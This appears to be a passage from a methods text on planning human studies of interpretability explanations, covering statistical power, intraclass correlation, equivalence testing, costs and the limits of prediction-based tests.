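Suppose that people are right 60% of the time without maps, and the researchers want to detect an improvement to 65%. They accept a 5% risk of a false positive and want an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size, known as 80% power. The number of independent judgements needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35] / (0.65 − 0.60)² ≈ 1,470

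where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power.

Judgements from the same person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in judgements that comes from lasting differences between people. If each person makes m judgements, the total must grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each person makes 20 judgements and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Each group then needs about 2,870 judgements, or 143 people, and the whole study needs 572 people.

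| Judgements per person | People per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,470 |
| 20 | 143 |
| 40 | 108 |
| 100 | 87 |

Each additional judgement per person reduces the number of people needed by less than the one before. If ρ is 0.05, that number can't fall below about 73 per group, however many judgements each person makes. Researchers should estimate ρ in a pilot, because a higher value means they need more people. If ρ is 0.10, they need 213 people per group with 20 judgements each.

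The calculation covers only one comparison. Comparing real maps with all three controls requires about 191 people per group if the researchers divide the 5% risk of a false positive equally among the three comparisons. They should also draw the photographs from a large pool, since a result based on the same 20 photographs might not hold for others.

Few interpretability studies approach this size. *C²R* (2026) used three annotators, who made 450 predictions each. If ρ was 0.05, those 1,350 predictions carried about as much information about people in general as 58 independent ones. The annotators' only role was to check a language model's judgements, which matched theirs 97.3% of the time, but a study of that size could not detect a five-point effect of an explanation.

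### When the result is null

The claim that maps raised confidence without raising accuracy contains a null result, so it needs an equivalence test like the one in the pension study. The researchers might decide beforehand that an improvement of less than 5 points would not justify using the maps, and set the equivalence bounds at −5 and +5.

The researchers then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each bound. If the whole interval lies between the bounds, they can conclude that any effect is too small to matter.

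In the invented results, the real maps raised accuracy by 1 point. With 143 people per group, the confidence interval runs from about −2 to +4, so the researchers can rule out a 5-point improvement. With 30 people per group, the same result would give an interval from −5.5 to +7.5. The difference would again be non-significant, but the maps might raise accuracy by 7 points or lower it by 5.

If the maps have no effect, a study with 143 people per group would establish equivalence only about 74% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 160 people per group. Researchers also need to set the equivalence bounds before seeing the data, because widening them afterward can make almost any difference count as negligible.

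Planting an effect gives researchers another check, as it did for Chen. Before the main study, they could tell a small group the classifier's rule in a plain sentence. If even these people don't predict the classifier's output better, the task is too hard or confusing to show the benefit of any explanation.

### Costs and limits

A study of 572 people costs far more than a test that uses a language model instead. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 variants of a prediction test with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. They present such tests as an approximation that can help researchers decide which human studies are worth paying for.

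Most of the participants a study can afford are crowd workers, who may care little about the classifier and may never have seen a saliency map. Researchers know more about networks, have theories to defend, and spend days rather than minutes on an explanation, so their errors could be rarer or more elaborate. Few laboratories could recruit 143 specialists per group. With 15 per group, each making 20 judgements, a study could reliably detect only a large improvement, such as one from 60% to 75%.

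A rule that researchers can plant and verify is probably simpler than most of what a large model learns, so people may over-interpret explanations of real models more often than the study suggests. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls for tests on realistic tasks that have known answers and weren't chosen to make a method look good. It also calls for "model organisms", models that researchers understand deeply enough to try new methods on. Such models could narrow the gap between planted rules and what large models learn.

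Prediction tests can also miss useful explanations. Arora's participants learned to change a classifier's answers without learning to predict them, and an engineer may need only a hint about where to look for a fault. For these uses, a better test is whether people with the explanation fix more faults than people who can see only the model's inputs and outputs. The same four groups could be compared on how many faults they fix instead of how accurately they predict.
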